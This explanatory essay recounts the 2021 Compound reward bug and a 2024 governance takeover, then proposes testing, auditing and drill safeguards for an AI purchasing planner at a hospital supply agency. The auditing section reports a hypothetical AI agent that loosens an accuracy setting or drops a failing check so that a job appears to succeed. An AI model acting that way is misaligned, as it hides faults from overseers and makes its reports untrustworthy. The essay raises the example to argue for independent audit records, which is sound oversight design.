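Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Users who deposit or borrow cryptocurrency receive rewards in Compound's own token, COMP, and COMP holders vote on changes to the programs. *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain governance, describes a seven-day process from proposal to execution, including a fixed two-day wait after the vote. The delay lets users examine a change and leave if they dislike it. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, the delay was also meant to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through.

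In September 2021 a developer, Tyler Loewen, proposed separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers and fixes for three bugs. The proposal, *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, listed expanded tests, nearly a month on a test network, and a review by Compound Labs, the company that originally built the service. It passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September.

One of the repairs introduced a worse bug, which BlockSec's *The Compound Security Incident Caused by a Bugfix* (2021) traces to a single comparison. The program calculated a user's reward from how far a market's index had risen above the user's starting point. The new code began each market's index at a fixed number, but it gave users that number as their starting point only if the index was greater than it. In six markets the index equaled the number, so some users kept a starting point of zero, and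 the program paid them as if the index had risen from zero. One of them received 4,467 COMP, worth about 1.3 million dollars, in a single transaction.

The faulty program held about 280,000 COMP, which at first seemed to be the most it could lose. But more COMP kept flowing in from the main reserve, and on 3 October Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, reported another 202,472.5. Bloomberg added the two amounts to get the figure in its headline, *DeFi Platform’s Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million*.

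Nobody could switch off Compound's rewards. According to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), a small group chosen by the community could pause deposits, borrowing, transfers and the forced sale of collateral, but this was not a full shutdown. Compound's team removed the option to claim tokens from the website, but users could still claim them directly from the programs.

Within hours, another developer proposed suspending all rewards, but the proposal had to go through the same seven-day process as the faulty one. It would also have broken other companies' services that claimed rewards automatically. The developer cancelled it after the vote, and a narrower repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug.

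Leshner asked recipients to return the tokens and keep 10% as a reward. He also threatened to report the rest to the tax authority as income, for which he later apologised (Fortune, 2021). In a newsletter on 14 October, Compound (2021) counted about 163,000 COMP returned, 130,000 never claimed and 200,000 still missing. Recipients had thus returned about 45% of what they had wrongly claimed. The missing tokens were worth roughly 60 million dollars, well below the headline figure, which included unclaimed tokens.

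The change had passed tests, a test network, expert review and a vote, but these four checks were clearly not independent. Loewen had written the code and changed the tests himself, and the expanded tests were meant to keep the old bugs from returning. A test network would reveal the new bug only if some of its accounts were in the same unusual state. The voters probably relied on the other three checks. Nobody has measured how much the checks overlapped.

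The seven-day process also delayed the repair. Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47* discusses two remedies: an emergency group that can bypass the normal process, like the one at Compound's competitor Aave, and a shorter vote that requires a larger majority. The argument against shortening the process is that someone hostile can outvote Compound's other voters. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes a July 2024 proposal to move 499,000 COMP into a program that its backers controlled. A large investor known as Humpy had borrowed 118,089 COMP, along with its voting rights, from Compound itself. The proposal passed. Opponents saw this coming but could not stop it because nobody had a veto. Its backers later withdrew the proposal as part of a deal.

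Both episodes suggest making it quick to stop something but slow to start it. An emergency group that could only pause rewards, and only for a few days, would have limited the losses in 2021 without being able to take any money itself. The pause also has to be limited to the affected markets. The repair that finally took effect let rewards continue in the others.

*Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) describes how Compound's voters later hired an outside auditor, OpenZeppelin, to review new proposals. This added a check by people who had not written the code.

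### Four tests of the whole system

The agency can test its safeguards together by planting faults in a copy of the system. Each safeguard should examine every fault, including those that another has already caught. Suppose the agency plants 60 faults, of which the order limits miss 24 and the checking model misses 15. If the two failed independently, both would miss about 6. If both miss 12, they share a weakness, and staff should look for what those 12 faults have in common. Even if no fault gets past every safeguard, the true escape rate could still be about 5%, because 60 faults is a small sample.

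Some of the faults should affect the safeguards themselves. Staff can disconnect the limit service and see whether orders stop or go through unchecked. They can also remove the price data. At Citigroup, missing price data made a $444 billion order look like a $58 million one.

In a drill with the planner switched off, buyers have to keep the hospitals supplied by hand. If each order takes six minutes, 400 orders take 40 hours, or a full eight-hour day for five buyers. An agency with three buyers on duty can place only 240 orders that day, so it needs to know in advance which 160 can wait. The drill should sometimes happen at night or on a holiday, when fewer people are available.

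The agency should time its rollbacks under the normal rules to see which safeguards slow them down. If every new version of the planner must go through eight weeks of shadow and parallel running, a strict reading would require the same of an old version being restored. The agency would then have to keep the faulty version or rely on the fallback rule for two months. It could exempt versions that have already passed, once an engineer has confirmed that they work.

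Finally, auditors should review every override of a limit. If 38 of 40 overrides in a quarter were for good orders, the limit is probably too low. They should also check whether the same person keeps requesting overrides and whether the other two orders had anything in common.

### What an auditor should ask for

DeBardeleben gives an example of why the planner must not control the evidence. An AI agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation could loosen an accuracy setting or drop the check that revealed the problem, so the job would finish and nobody would see what was wrong. The auditor should therefore take records from systems that the planner cannot change, and should not report to the purchasing department.

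| Record | Result that fails the system |
|---|---|
| List of what the safeguards share | Two safeguards that the risk calculation treats as independent use the same data |
| Results of the planted faults, for each safeguard separately | An order above a limit reaches the payment system |
| Test of a disconnected safeguard | Orders go through unchecked |
| Log of overrides and changes to limits | An entry has no name or reason, or the same person requested and approved it |
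| Timings of stops and rollbacks | Staff on a normal night shift cannot stop the planner within 15 minutes, or cannot cancel held orders before the hold expires |
| Reviewers' decisions on planted orders | They approve faulty orders almost as often as sound ones |

Missing records should count as a failure, since otherwise a department could pass by not keeping any. The mandate should also state what happens after a failure. The agency could limit the planner to proposing orders until the auditor has repeated the test. Approving every order would take buyers 20 hours a day, so managers would have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

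### What the safeguards cost

One drill a year at all 200 hospitals and one a month at 20 hospitals would cost 176,000 euros a year, based on the fallback rule's extra cost of 80,000 euros a day. Two full-time testers at 80,000 each would bring the total to 336,000, or about 0.05% of the agency's spending. In the earlier example, 4 million euros in bad orders cost the agency 1.56 million after cancellations and returns. Testing would have to prevent one such loss every four and a half years to pay for itself. The layers-of-protection analysis estimates only one in 16 years, so savings alone wouldn't justify the whole programme. The better argument for testing is that a fault could leave patients without essential drugs, a harm not included in this calculation.

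Delay also costs money. Under the staged release plan, the last group of hospitals adopts a new rule after 20 weeks. The revised stock rule saves 1.2 million euros a year, so the agency would forgo about 350,000 euros during the rollout. The agency should shorten the stages for changes that are small and easy to undo.

Staff can also lose the skill to do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need the most skill, but that skills fade when seldom used. A buyer who has approved orders for five years without placing one may no longer know which supplier can deliver insulin overnight. The drills with the planner switched off help prevent this, but one day a month is little practice. The agency could also have buyers take turns placing the orders for a few hospitals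 by hand all year.

A more serious objection is that visible safeguards encourage people to hand over too much control. If the agency's board believes that a costly mistake will happen once in 125 years, it may double the daily cap or let the planner buy scarce drugs. If the true rate is once in 16 years, the agency could end up worse off than if it had fewer safeguards and gave the planner a smaller mandate. The fuel-depot analyses are some evidence against this. Although many of them overstated the depots' protection, 11 of the 15 still recommended a better shut-off system, and only three concluded that the existing one was enough. But the companies knew that a regulator would read the analyses, which may have made them more cautious.

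Removing the safeguards would not necessarily make people more careful, because people also delegate without them, as the bank customers who gave AI agents their passwords did. It would be better to let the planner do more only after testing the whole system, and to base that decision on the escape rate measured in the tests. For example, the board could require two clean audits in a row before raising the daily cap from 3 million euros to 4 million, and could automatically lower it again after a failed audit.
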